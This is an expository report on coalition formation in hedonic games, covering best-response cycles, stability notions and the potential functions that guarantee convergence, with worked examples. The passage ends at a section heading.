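# Best-response cycles in coalition formation and when a potential function guarantees convergence

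## Groups, single-player moves and stable partitions

Coalition formation is the branch of game theory that studies how individuals sort themselves into groups. The usual examples are shared flats, clubs, research teams and military alliances, because what members get from these groups depends largely on who else belongs. One way to model the sorting is to start with some division into groups and let individuals move one at a time, each to a group they prefer to their current one. Often the moves stop because nobody has a better group to join, but they can also lead back to the starting division, after which the same moves can repeat for ever.

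The model behind most of this work comes from economics. Drèze and Greenberg (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, gave each individual a utility that depends on a bundle of goods and on their group, and asked when nobody has both the incentive and the opportunity to change groups. Later writers mostly dropped the goods, leaving a pure version in which only the group matters. Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, traces this version to papers of 2001 and 2002. One interpretation is that every group has settled in advance how to share whatever it earns, so a player who knows the members also knows the payoff.

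A hedonic game has a finite number n of players, each of whom ranks all the groups that could contain them, with ties allowed. Players do not care how those outside their group are arranged. A partition, or coalition structure, divides all the players into non-overlapping groups. With ten players, each ranking covers 512 groups, and there are 115,975 partitions. Writers therefore usually assume a rule that generates the rankings instead of listing them. For example, a player may rank groups by the sum of the separate values they give the other members, or by size alone.

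### Moves and cycles

In an improving move, only one player changes group, and that player ends up strictly better off. The player can join any existing group or, unless the number of groups is limited, form a new group of one. A best response is an improving move to the group the mover likes best among all those available. Players in this model are short-sighted because they compare only their groups immediately before and after the move and ignore how others will react.

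A cycle is a sequence of improving moves that returns to its starting partition. It is a best-response cycle if every move in it is a best response. A finite set of players has only finitely many partitions, so an infinite sequence of improving moves must visit some partition twice, and the moves between the two visits form a cycle. Improving moves can therefore continue forever exactly when a cycle exists.

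The smallest cycle needs two players. A wants to be with B, and B wants to be alone. There are only two partitions, one with A and B together and one with them apart. When they are together, B leaves, and when they are apart, A joins B, so neither partition is stable. Both moves are best responses because the player who moves has only one place to go. Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga (2011), in *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players*, call this the stalker game. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022), in *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, call it run-and-chase. They point out that real people would not keep it up for long, because A would get frustrated or B would relent, and they study preferences that change in this way.

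### Whose consent a move needs

Whether B can run and A can chase depends on whose consent a move needs. Anyone who finds a house can move into a residential neighbourhood, whatever the neighbours think, but joining a shared flat requires the agreement of the people who already live there. *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski, 2022) adds the example of the European Union, which a country can join only if all current members approve. In some groups, leaving also requires the members' consent. Karakaya's example is a criminal organisation, which can hardly let someone who knows its secrets leave.

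Three notions of stability correspond to these situations:

- A partition is Nash stable if no player has an improving move, with nobody's consent required.
- It is individually stable (IS) if no player has an improving move that every member of the receiving group would accept.
- It is contractually individually stable (CIS) if no player has an improving move that both the receiving group and the abandoned group would accept.

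A member accepts a move if it does not make them worse off, so indifferent members count as consenting. When a player leaves to form a group alone, the new group has no existing members who could object. Each added condition rules out some moves, so a Nash stable partition is also individually stable, and an individually stable partition is also contractually individually stable.

A three-player game in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) shows that the three notions differ. Player 1 most prefers to be with player 2 only, then to be alone, then to be in the group of three, and least prefers to be with player 3 only. Players 2 and 3 each most prefer the group of three, least prefer being alone, and are indifferent between the two pairs they could join.

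| Partition | An improving move | Who objects | Stable in which sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2,3} | none | | Nash, IS and CIS |
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 joins {1,2} | 1, in the receiving group | IS and CIS |
| {1,2,3} | 1 leaves to be alone | 2 and 3, in the abandoned group | CIS only |
| {1,3}, {2} | 2 joins {1,3} | nobody | none |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 2 joins 1 | nobody | none |

If joining a group requires its members' consent, A and B stop cycling. B can still leave, since forming a group of one needs nobody's approval, but A cannot follow because B refuses. The partition with the two apart is therefore individually stable. If leaving also requires the consent of the group's other members, the partition with the two together is stable too, though only because A will not let B leave.

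Still, requiring a group's consent before a player can join does not prevent every cycle. Brandt and colleagues construct a game with seven players who care only about the size of their group. Players 1 and 2 keep changing groups, each time with the consent of the group they join, and after six moves everyone is back where they began. The same game has an individually stable partition, {1}, {3,5,6}, {2,4,7}, which the cycle never reaches.

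Requiring consent from both the group a player leaves and the group the player joins prevents all cycles. Each move benefits the mover, leaves no member of those two groups worse off, and does not affect anyone else, so no partition can recur. Sung and Dimitrov use this to bound the number of moves. A player has 2^(n−1) possible groups and can therefore move up the ranking at most 2^(n−1) − 1 times, so the process takes at most n(2^(n−1) − 1) moves, or nine for three players. The sum of the players' positions in their rankings is a simple potential function, a number assigned to each partition that changes in the same direction with every move.

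This is of limited value, because a veto on leaving can keep people in groups they hate. But if the process begins with everyone alone, nobody ever becomes worse off than they would be alone. Aziz and colleagues use this to find partitions that are contractually individually stable and acceptable to every player.

Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, express all of these notions with one voting rule. A move needs the support of a certain fraction of the group the player leaves and a certain fraction of the group the player joins, counting only members who are not indifferent. Setting both fractions to zero gives Nash stability, zero for exit and one for entry gives individual stability, and one for both gives contractual individual stability. One for exit and zero for entry gives contractual Nash stability, which Karakaya compares to an army of volunteers,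 easy to enter and hard to leave. Of these four notions, only contractual individual stability guarantees a stable partition in every hedonic game, and *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) still reports the same result.

### Four claims about reaching stability

"This game is stable" can mean several things, and the literature does not always keep them apart. Four claims are worth separating:

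- A stable partition exists.
- Some sequence of moves reaches a stable partition.
- A random order of moves reaches a stable partition with probability 1.
- Every sequence of moves reaches a stable partition.

The list runs from weak to strong. A stable partition can exist without the players ever reaching it, as happens when a player C is added to the run-and-chase pair. C dislikes being in a pair, and finds being alone and being in a group of three equally good. A and B dislike being in a pair with C, but like the group of three best of all. The partition with all three together is then Nash stable. If everyone starts alone, however, C never has a reason to move, and A chases B for ever. This game is artificial, but Brandt and colleagues report that in established classes of games, too, sometimes the only stable partition puts everybody in a single group and the players' own moves never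 lead there.

A sequence of moves that reaches stability is useful mainly to someone who can tell the players when to move, such as a central authority. Players left to themselves may move in an order that never reaches stability, as in the three-player game in the table. From {1,3}, {2}, player 1 can leave to be alone, player 3 can then rejoin player 1, and the two can repeat these moves forever. Yet from each of the five partitions, some sequence of moves leads to {1}, {2,3}, which is Nash stable.

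If every improving move is equally likely at each step, the process soon leaves this loop. There are three improving moves from {1,3}, {2}, and one of them continues the loop. There are five when everyone is alone, and again one continues it. The probability of a full lap is therefore 1/15, and that of ten laps in a row is about one in 600 billion. More generally, if a stable partition can be reached from every partition, then there are a number of moves L and a probability p > 0 such that the process, from any partition, reaches stability within L moves with probability at least p. The chance that it is still running after kL moves is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Being able to reach a stable partition from the starting partition alone is not enough, because an unlucky first move can lead to a partition from which no stable one can be reached.

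In the loop between players 1 and 3, player 1's move to be alone is an improving move but not a best response, because player 1 would rather join player 2. If the players make only best responses, the game always settles. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, describe a case where best responses do cycle, in a computer network rather than a set of groups. Three nodes send traffic to one destination, either directly or through one particular neighbour. Each node most prefers a route through that neighbour and then the remaining node, followed by the direct route, and then a route through the neighbour alone. The only stable state has all three sending directly, but the nodes can also go round a loop of six best responses. At some points in the loop, two nodes can improve by moving. If one moves first, the loop continues, and if the other does,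 the nodes reach the stable state. Best responses can lead to the stable state from every state, so a random order of moves reaches it with probability 1.

Best responses are safer than other improving moves in the table's game, but Fabrikant and colleagues also give a game where the opposite holds. Two players each choose heads, tails or a third option. If both choose heads or tails, one player (the matcher) wins when the choices match and the other wins when they differ. The winner gets 2 and the loser nothing. If both choose the third option, each gets 3. The matcher gets 1 for choosing it against tails, and all other payoffs involving it are 0. If both players start on heads or tails, best responses cycle forever, because the loser can always get 2 by switching between heads and tails, which is more than the third option would pay. But if the matcher is losing with heads against tails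 and moves to the third option for a gain of 1, the opponent's best reply is also the third option, and both end up with 3.

In this report, a game is weakly acyclic if from every partition some sequence of best responses reaches a stable partition, even though other sequences may cycle. Fabrikant and colleagues call this weak acyclicity under best response, to distinguish it from the looser version that allows any improving move. A game has the finite improvement property if every sequence of improving moves ends, whoever moves and in whatever order. Zech and Bullinger use "possible" and "necessary" convergence for a similar contrast. Guaranteed convergence will mean that every sequence reaches a stable partition. A guarantee for all improving moves also covers best responses and moves that need consent, since both are improving moves. A guarantee for either of these narrower kinds does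 not carry over to improving moves in general.

### Fixed sites and free founding

So far a player could always leave and found a new group, but in many situations that is impossible or impractical. *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation* (Milchtaich and Winter, 2001) attaches each group to a site or jurisdiction, which limits the number of groups. Players want to be with people like themselves, and they judge a group by their average distance to its other members. If players could always found new groups, the game would be trivial, because a player who is alone has an average distance of zero and can do no better. That solution is not available when there are only two sites. The paper gives an example with five people, located at points in a plane, in which none of the 30 ways to divide them between two sites is stable.

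A limit on the number of groups can also create stability. If A and B have only one site, B cannot move away from A, so the only possible partition is stable even though B is unhappy.

Karakaya connects fixed sites with free founding. Let each of n players choose one of n + 1 labels, and let players with the same label form a group. At least one label is always free, so a player can leave to be alone by choosing it. The stable outcomes of this game are exactly the Nash stable partitions of the hedonic game. Free founding is therefore the special case of fixed sites in which all sites are equally good and one is always free. A theorem that holds for any number of identical sites applies to free founding, but a theorem about free founding may fail when sites are scarce. Fixed sites also slightly change what counts as returning to an earlier state. With two sites, A and B are together again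 after two moves, but at the other site, and they need two more moves to get back to where they were. This difference matters if one site is better than the other.

A model can set the number of sites and the need for consent independently. Watts's *Formation of Segregated and Integrated Groups* (2006) fixes the number of groups and lets a person join one only if its members approve. Under those rules, B could move only if an existing group agreed to take B in.

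## Potential functions and improvement paths, 1973 to 1996

Once every group has a site or a label, choosing a group is like choosing a strategy in any other game, so general results about games apply. A state is a list of all the players' choices, and a Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody has an improving move. If the choices are sites, a Nash equilibrium is the same thing as a Nash stable partition. The basic theory of when improving moves end grew out of such games between 1973 and 1996, and its main tool is the potential function.

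Every improving move raises the potential, so the players can never return to an earlier state. Since n players choosing among r sites have only r^n possible states, they can make at most r^n − 1 improving moves before reaching a state where nobody can improve. A potential therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists and that the players will reach one in whatever order they move.

For convergence to be guaranteed, players have to move one at a time. If two players who want to be alone share one of two sites and leave at the same moment, they meet again at the other site, and this can go on forever even though the game has a potential. The number of states also has to be finite. Kukushkin (2012), in *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, cites a two-player game with infinitely many options in which best responses never cycle and yet no equilibrium exists.

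### Rosenthal's sum

Robert Rosenthal's *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium* (1973) introduced what later writers call congestion games. Each player chooses a combination of resources, much as a driver chooses a route made up of several roads. A resource pays all its users the same amount, which depends only on how many there are, and a player's payoff is the sum over the resources they use. The case closest to group formation is the one in which each player chooses a single site. If S_k(m) is the payoff to each of m players at site k, and n_k players are there, Rosenthal's potential is

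P = the sum, over all sites k, of S_k(1) + S_k(2) + … + S_k(n_k).

P is the total the players would collect if they arrived one at a time and each received the payoff for the number at their site on arrival. Moving from site k to site j removes the last term for site k, S_k(n_k), which is the player's old payoff, and adds S_j(n_j + 1), which is their new payoff. P therefore changes by exactly the player's own gain or loss.

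For example, let three players choose between sites X and Y. X pays 9 to a player who is alone, 6 each to two players and 4 each to three. Y pays 3, 2 and 1. If all three start at Y, they move to X one by one:

| Players at X | Players at Y | Mover's payoff | P | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 → 9 | 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 → 6 | 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 | 15 |
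| 3 | 0 | 3 → 4 | 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 | 12 |

P can rise while the players' total payoff falls. The last move raises P by 1, the mover's gain, but lowers the payoff of each of the two players already at X by 2, so the total falls from 15 to 12.

The sum works whether more players make a site better or worse, as long as everyone values the site alike. Players who care only about the size of their group, and who agree on the value of each size, can therefore never cycle. This result doesn't cover the run-and-chase pair, because A gains from sharing a site while B loses.

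### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's *Potential Games* (1996) developed a general theory of such functions. It distinguishes potentials by how closely they follow the movers' payoffs:

- An exact potential changes by exactly the mover's gain or loss.
- A weighted potential changes in proportion to the mover's gain or loss, with a fixed positive weight for each player.
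- An ordinal potential rises if the mover gains, falls if the mover loses and stays level if the mover is indifferent.
- A generalized ordinal potential rises whenever the mover gains, with no condition on moves that leave the mover indifferent.

Each kind of potential is a special case of the next. Rosenthal's sum is an exact potential. Doubling one player's payoffs in the example would not change that player's behaviour, but it would make P a weighted potential instead of an exact one. Squaring them would also preserve the player's ranking, but gains of 1 and 4 would become 7 and 32, which are not in the same proportion, so P would be only an ordinal potential. Players in a hedonic game who merely rank groups have no payoffs to add up, so only the two ordinal kinds make sense until someone assigns numerical payoffs.

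Ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials differ only when a player is indifferent. In a loop of four moves where three movers gain and the fourth is indifferent, an ordinal potential would have to rise three times, stay level once and end at its starting value, which is impossible. A generalized ordinal potential can fall on the fourth move. The players do not complete the loop, because the indifferent player has no reason to move.

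A finite game has a generalized ordinal potential exactly when it has the finite improvement property. One direction holds because a potential rules out cycles. Milchtaich's *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* gives a short proof of the other. If there are no cycles, every state s has a longest sequence of improving moves starting from it. Let P(s) be minus the length of that sequence. When an improving move leads from s to t, the longest sequence from s has at least one more move than the longest from t, so P rises by at least 1.

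This potential can't be used to prove that a game converges, because it exists only if every sequence ends. But the result means that a convergent game always has some potential, even if nobody has found a convenient formula for it. Using ordered lists of numbers as potentials, compared entry by entry, doesn't cover more finite games than using single numbers. Kukushkin notes that requiring numbers is harmless in a finite game, since one can sort the lists and number them from lowest to highest. Lists are sometimes easier to write down, though.

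For the study of groups, the most useful consequence is that a single cycle of improving moves rules out a generalized ordinal potential, and therefore the other three kinds. If A wants to be with B but B wants to be apart from A, then A joins B, B leaves, and the players are back where they started. Not every hedonic game therefore has a potential, and guaranteeing one requires restricting preferences.

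### The four-move test

One can test for an exact potential without guessing its formula. The test uses two players with two options each, while everyone else's choices stay fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. If an exact potential P exists, each mover's gain equals the change in P. P ends where it began, so the four gains must sum to zero.

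In the example with sites X and Y, let player 3 stay at X while players 1 and 2 start at Y. Player 1 moves to X and gains 4, and player 2 follows and gains 1. Player 1 then returns to Y and loses 1, and player 2 returns and loses 4, so the four payoff changes sum to zero.

Suppose two players like each other's company, but one values it at 2 and the other at 1. If they start at different sites, the gains around the loop are 2, −1, 2 and −1. The sum is 2, so the game has no exact potential. (When players value each other pair by pair, the sum is zero only if the two values in each pair are equal.) But these two players never cycle, because they meet once and stay together, so a nonzero sum is not evidence of a cycle. The game does have a weighted potential, a function equal to 1 when the players are together and 0 when they are apart.

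Monderer and Shapley proved that the test is also sufficient, so an exact potential exists if the gains sum to zero around every such loop. Any longer sequence of moves that returns to its start can be reordered by swapping consecutive moves by different players. Each swap leaves the total gain unchanged, because the totals for the two orders differ by the sum around one four-move loop, which is zero. Repeated swaps put all of player 1's moves first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Each player ends up with the option they started with, so the gains within each block sum to zero. The total gain between two states is therefore the same along every route, and P can be defined as the total gain from some fixed starting state.

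A game can have a cycle of six improving moves and none of four, so ruling out four-move cycles does not establish the finite improvement property.

### Players who value sites differently

*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) starts from Rosenthal's model but lets payoffs differ between players. It requires that each player choose a single site and that no player's payoff at a site rise as more players join it. One motivating case is a 1979 experiment in which the biologist Manfred Milinsky fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food supplied at each end, so none could eat more by switching. Milchtaich's model also allows for fish that differ in their tastes or their fear of predators.

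Every game of this kind has an equilibrium. If there are only two sites, it also has the finite improvement property, which can be proved without a potential. In a cycle, some player's move would bring site 2 to its most crowded. That player must prefer site 2 at its most crowded to site 1 at its emptiest, and so would never move back. But a cycle requires every player to return to where they started, so no cycle can exist.

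With three sites, improving moves can cycle even if there are only two players. Player 1 most wants to be alone at site 1, then to be at site 2, then to be at site 3, and least wants to share site 1. Company at sites 2 and 3 makes no difference to player 1. Player 2 has the same preferences with sites 1 and 2 exchanged. Suppose player 1 starts at site 3 and player 2 at site 2. Player 1 joins player 2, who then leaves for site 3. Player 1 moves on to site 1, and player 2 follows. Player 1 then goes back to site 3 and player 2 to site 2, which completes a cycle of six improving moves. There is no four-move cycle, because that would require one player who seeks the other's company and one who avoids it, and here both avoid it.

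Four of the six moves are not best responses. In the first move, for instance, player 1 could have site 1 alone but joins player 2. If players make only best responses, they soon settle with one at site 1 and the other at site 2. Best responses also converge in every other two-player game in Milchtaich's class. A move can hurt only players at the site the mover joins. With two players, the one who is hurt moves next, to the best site available, leaving the other alone at a site that was already their best choice when shared.

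This argument fails with three players. In Milchtaich's example, player 1's favourite site is 3, followed by 2. Player 2's favourite is 1, followed by 3, and player 3's is 2, followed by 1. Multiplied by six, the payoffs are 4 for being alone at one's favourite site, 2 for being alone at the second favourite, −1 for sharing the second favourite with one other player and −2 for sharing the favourite with one other. The remaining site pays −60. Every move in this cycle is a best response:

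| Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Next move | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1 | | 1 to site 3 | 2 → 4 |
| 2, 3 | | 1 | 2 to site 3 | −2 → −1 |
| 3 | | 1, 2 | 3 to site 2 | 2 → 4 |
| | 3 | 1, 2 | 1 to site 2 | −2 → −1 |
| | 1, 3 | 2 | 2 to site 1 | 2 → 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | | 3 to site 1 | −2 → −1 |

After the sixth move, the players are back in the first row. The game has two equilibria, one with each player alone at their favourite site and one with each alone at their second favourite. The cycle reaches neither, but in each row a second player also wants to move, and that player's best response leads straight to an equilibrium. In the first row, for example, player 2 could go to the empty site 3. If the two players are equally likely to move first, the process leaves the cycle with probability one half at each step, which takes two moves on average. The chance of completing all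 six moves of the cycle is 1 in 64.

Milchtaich proved that from any state of a game with n players and r sites, some sequence of at most r·n(n + 1)/2 best responses reaches an equilibrium. For three players and three sites, the bound is 18 moves. The proof frees the players one at a time, each after the earlier ones have settled. A newly freed player may crowd out another, who moves and crowds out a third, and so on. Each player in this chain picks a new site when that site is at its most crowded and the other sites are at their least crowded, so the choice stays best and nobody moves twice. A second chain, in which players fill the vacancies left behind, completes the step.

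An equilibrium may not exist when players have different weights, such as fish that eat at different rates. Milchtaich gives a three-player example with weights 1, 2 and 3. The players are arranged in a circle, and each has two sensible options and always wants the opposite of what the player before them chose. Three players cannot all do this at once, so the game has no equilibrium.

### Weak acyclicity

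Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) introduced weakly acyclic games, in which, from every state, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium, even if others cycle. In Young's model, people drawn at random from a large population repeatedly play the same game, and each chooses the best reply to a sample of others' past choices. Bokrantz summarises the results in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (2010). Young's example of a two-player game with a best-response cycle of length twelve shows that having an equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. In a weakly acyclic game, however, play does settle on an equilibrium if each player sees a small enough part of the record. Young required the equilibrium to be strict, meaning that every player would lose by changing, but Milchtaich later dropped this condition.

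Bokrantz describes how players can fail to coordinate without the randomness that incomplete samples provide. Two players each decide whether to yield. If exactly one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets √2; otherwise both get nothing. Suppose both consult the whole record and have always made the same choice as each other. They then have the same expectations, so they make the same choice again and never coordinate. The √2 payoff ensures that they are never indifferent. If they moved one at a time, a single move would be enough for them to coordinate.

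Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, count all potential games, coordination games and games that players can solve by discarding inferior options as weakly acyclic. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that a game is weakly acyclic if every game formed by restricting the players' options has exactly one equilibrium. It is not sufficient for every restricted game to have at least one. Milchtaich and Winter found that when players choose the group whose average member is most like them, moves can cycle, but some sequence of moves always leads to an equilibrium.

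Convergence in these games can depend on the order of moves. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) found in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* that the order is essentially irrelevant to convergence in potential games but has an extreme effect across all possible games.

Milchtaich's paper on weak potentials describes this in terms of priority rules, which forbid some moves but always leave at least one available unless the state is an equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when some priority rule eliminates every cycle. Letting the player with the most to gain move first would end the three-player cycle at once. The corresponding function, a weak potential, can be raised by some improving move from every state that is not an equilibrium. One example is minus the number of moves to the nearest equilibrium. All six states of the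 three-player cycle have the value −1, so the players can go round without changing the function's value, although a move that raises it to 0 is always available.

### Best-response potentials

In the two-player game with three sites, best responses always settle but other improving moves can cycle. None of Monderer and Shapley's potentials can exist for it. Voorneveld (2000), in *Best-response potential games*, introduced a kind of potential that covers such cases. It need only pick out best responses. Whatever the other players are doing, the options that give a player the highest payoff must be the same options that give the function its highest value. The following numbers meet this condition in the two-player game:

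| | Player 2 at site 1 | Player 2 at site 2 | Player 2 at site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at site 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 at site 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 at site 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The highest number in each column marks player 1's best response, and the highest in each row marks player 2's. Switching to a best response always raises the number, so best responses cannot cycle. The values around the six-move cycle are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The two best responses raise the number from 0 to 1, and the other four moves lower it or leave it unchanged, so the function does not guarantee convergence when players accept any improvement. As Dragone, Lambertini and Palestini note in *A Class of Best-Response Potential Games*, every exact potential is also a best-response potential, but some best-response potentials are not exact potentials.

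Kukushkin argues that Voorneveld's definition is too strict in how it treats indifference. Suppose the loop with three gains and one indifferent mover occurs in a game with two players who have two options each. Every improving move is a best response, and so are both options of the indifferent player. Voorneveld's function would have to rise three times and stay level once around the loop, so it cannot exist, even though every sequence of improving best responses ends. Kukushkin's alternative, the Cournot potential, is an ordering of the states in which every improving best response leads to a higher state. In a finite game, such an ordering exists exactly when every sequence of improving best responses ends.

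## Symmetric preferences and other sources of a potential, from 2001

The simplest way to get an exact potential in a hedonic game is to have symmetric preferences, where any two players i and j place the same value, v_ij, on each other, whether positive or negative. Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson studied this case in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002). They assumed that preferences are also additively separable, meaning that a player's value for a group is the sum of the player's values for its other members, and being alone is worth 0. They proved that every such game has a Nash stable partition.

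The potential is

P = the sum of v_ij over all pairs of players who share a group.

When player i changes groups, P loses the values of i's pairs in the old group, which add up to i's old payoff, and gains the values of i's pairs in the new group, which add up to i's new payoff. All other pairs stay as they were, so P changes by exactly i's gain. A partition that maximizes P is therefore Nash stable. Brandt and colleagues note that P also guarantees that every sequence of improving moves ends at a Nash stable partition, though it may take a very large number of moves.

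For example, let three players have v_12 = 3, v_23 = 2 and v_13 = −1. Players 1 and 3 dislike each other, but both like player 2. If they start from the worst partition, they can pass through all five:

| Partition | Payoffs of 1, 2, 3 | P | Next move | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3}, {2} | −1, 0, −1 | −1 | 1 leaves to be alone | 1 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 joins 2 | 2 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 joins 1 | 1 |
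| {1,2}, {3} | 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 3 joins {1,2} | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 2, 5, 1 | 4 | none | |

Other sequences are shorter. Player 2 could join the other two at the start, and the process would end after one move. But every sequence ends with all three together, because that is the only partition in which nobody can improve.

The last move in the table lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and raises player 2's by 2, so the other players together gain 1, the same as the mover. The two gains are equal for every move because each pair's value counts once in P and twice in the players' total payoff. The total is therefore always 2P, and an improving move raises it by twice the mover's gain. In Rosenthal's congestion games, by contrast, the total can fall while the potential rises.

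Even so, the players may not reach the partition with the highest total. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) gives a four-player example. Players 1 and 2 value each other at 3, as do players 3 and 4, and every other pair has the value −1. When all four are together, each gets 1, and nobody leaves because a player alone gets 0. Each would get 3 if the group split into the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, but no player can cause that split alone.

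### Why the two values in a pair must match

Monderer and Shapley's four-move test fails without symmetry. Suppose players i and j start together at one of two fixed sites and everyone else stays put. Player i moves to the other site, j follows, i moves back, and j follows again. Each time i leaves, i loses v_i(j), the value i places on j. Each time j follows, j gains v_j(i). The other people at the two sites also affect the payoffs, but their effects on each player cancel when that player returns. The four gains therefore sum to 2(v_j(i) − v_i(j)).

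This sum is zero only if the two values are equal, so an additively separable game has an exact potential only if it is symmetric. In the run-and-chase game, A chases B and values B at 1, while B runs from A and values A at −1, so the sum is 2(1 − (−1)) = 4.

Convergence does not require symmetry, though. If player 2 in the three-player example doubles both of their values, so that they value player 1 at 6 and player 3 at 4, P becomes a weighted potential, just as Rosenthal's sum does when one player's payoffs double. The same holds if each player multiplies a set of symmetric values by their own positive factor.

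With three players, comparing two products shows whether such factors exist. The first is the value 1 places on 2, times the value 2 places on 3, times the value 3 places on 1. The second is the value 1 places on 3, times the value 3 places on 2, times the value 2 places on 1. If no value is zero and the players in each pair agree on whether they like each other, the factors exist exactly when the two products are equal. After player 2's values are doubled, both products are −12.

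A stable partition may not exist even if players agree on whether they like each other. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, reports that Bogomolnaia and Jackson found additively separable games with no individually stable partition, and hence no Nash stable one, in which no player dislikes someone who likes them, a condition that rules out run-and-chase.

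Five players in a ring illustrate how this can happen. Each values the next player round the ring at 2, the previous one at 1 and the other two at −4. Any group of three or more contains two players who are not neighbours, and each of them gets at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and would rather be alone. A stable partition could therefore contain only pairs of neighbours and single players, with at least one single player because five is odd. Suppose the players start in {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}. Player 4 gets 1 from player 3 and would get 2 from player 5, who would also gain, so 4 joins 5. That leaves player 3 alone, and player 2 now prefers 3 to 1. After five such moves, each player has moved once and the original partition is back. Only one player can improve at each step, so changing the order of moves cannot prevent the cycle. All players like their neighbours and are welcome wherever they move, but the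 cycle arises because each prefers the next neighbour to the previous one. Multiplying the values round the ring gives 32 in one direction and 1 in the other, so no rescaling of each player's values can make them symmetric.

### Teams inside groups

Suksompong extended the symmetric case from pairs to sets of any size. Under subset-neutral preferences, a single function w assigns a number to every set of players, and a player's payoff in a group is the sum of w over all the subsets of the group that include that player. In Suksompong's example, a police chief puts officers from the same subdivision into teams to work on cases. An officer values a subdivision by adding up the values of the teams they would work in, and a team is worth the same to all its members.

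The potential is the sum of w over every set of players that lies inside a single group. When a player moves, the sum loses the terms for the sets they belonged to in the old group and gains the terms for the sets they belong to in the new one, so it changes by exactly the player's gain. If w is zero for all sets of more than two players, this is the potential for symmetric pairs.

Larger teams allow preferences that pairs alone cannot produce. Suppose there are three players, with w = 0 for each player alone, 1 for each pair and −10 for the trio. Then a player gets 0 alone, 1 in a pair and 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 in the group of three. Each player welcomes either of the others but not both, which is impossible if a player's value for someone doesn't depend on who else is there.

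The model's restriction is that all players share the same w. Suksompong shows that if each player could have a separate function, the model would fit every hedonic game, including run-and-chase. One can assign values to small sets first, then give each larger set whatever value makes the player's total correct.

If the members of a group arrive one at a time, and each receives their payoff in the group as it stands on their arrival, the total does not depend on the order under subset-neutral preferences. This is because the players share w, so each subset's value is counted once, when its last member arrives. The total is the group's contribution to the potential. In run-and-chase, the order does matter, because the total is 1 if A arrives second and −1 if B does. Suksompong proves that preferences are subset-neutral when players care only about the size of their group and agree on what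 each size is worth. In that case, the total becomes Rosenthal's sum.

### Sharing what a group earns

Payoffs of this form also arise when groups earn money and divide it by the Shapley value. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) describes this value as a player's expected marginal contribution to the group, which is the average of what the player adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble. The payments always add up to what the group earns.

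An equivalent calculation shows why a potential exists. A set's synergy is the amount its players earn together beyond what its smaller subsets already account for, and it may be negative. The Shapley value divides each synergy equally among the members of the set. If w is each member's share, a player's payment is the sum of w over the subsets of their coalition that include them, so the payments are subset-neutral. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010) proves that an exact potential exists even if players choose among several parties, each with its own earnings function.

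Suppose player 1 earns 1 alone, player 2 earns 3 alone, and together they earn 5. If they share equally, each gets 2.5. Player 2 leaves because 3 is more than 2.5, player 1 rejoins player 2 because 2.5 is more than 1, and this repeats forever. Under the Shapley value, each player keeps what they would earn alone and they split the extra 1 they earn together, so player 1 gets 1.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. Both now prefer to be together, and the process stops.

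Slikker (2001), in *Coalition formation and potential games*, studied games in which players each choose the group they want to join, and one of two well-known rules turns these choices into a partition. For each rule, Slikker proved that exactly one way of dividing everything a group earns among its members produces a potential game.

If a player's payment depends only on their own group, a short argument identifies this method as the Shapley value. Let Q(S) be the amount by which the potential is higher when the players in S are together and everyone else is alone than when all players are alone. If member i leaves S to be alone, an exact potential must fall by i's payment in S minus what i earns alone. Hence

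Q(S) − Q(S without i) = i's payment in S − i's earnings alone.

The payments to the members of S sum to what S earns, so adding these equations for all members gives Q(S) in terms of earnings and the values of Q for smaller groups. Since Q is zero for a single player, this determines Q for every pair, then every trio and so on, and with it every payment. At most one rule can therefore satisfy the equations, and the Shapley value does. In the example, 2Q = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, so each player gets half a unit more than they earn alone.

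The stable outcomes of these games are also reasonably efficient if a team's profit grows more slowly as the team gets larger, as *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* assumes. With n players, the highest possible total profit is at most 2 − 1/n times the total in the worst Nash equilibrium, so every equilibrium yields more than half of the highest possible total.

### A common ranking of groups

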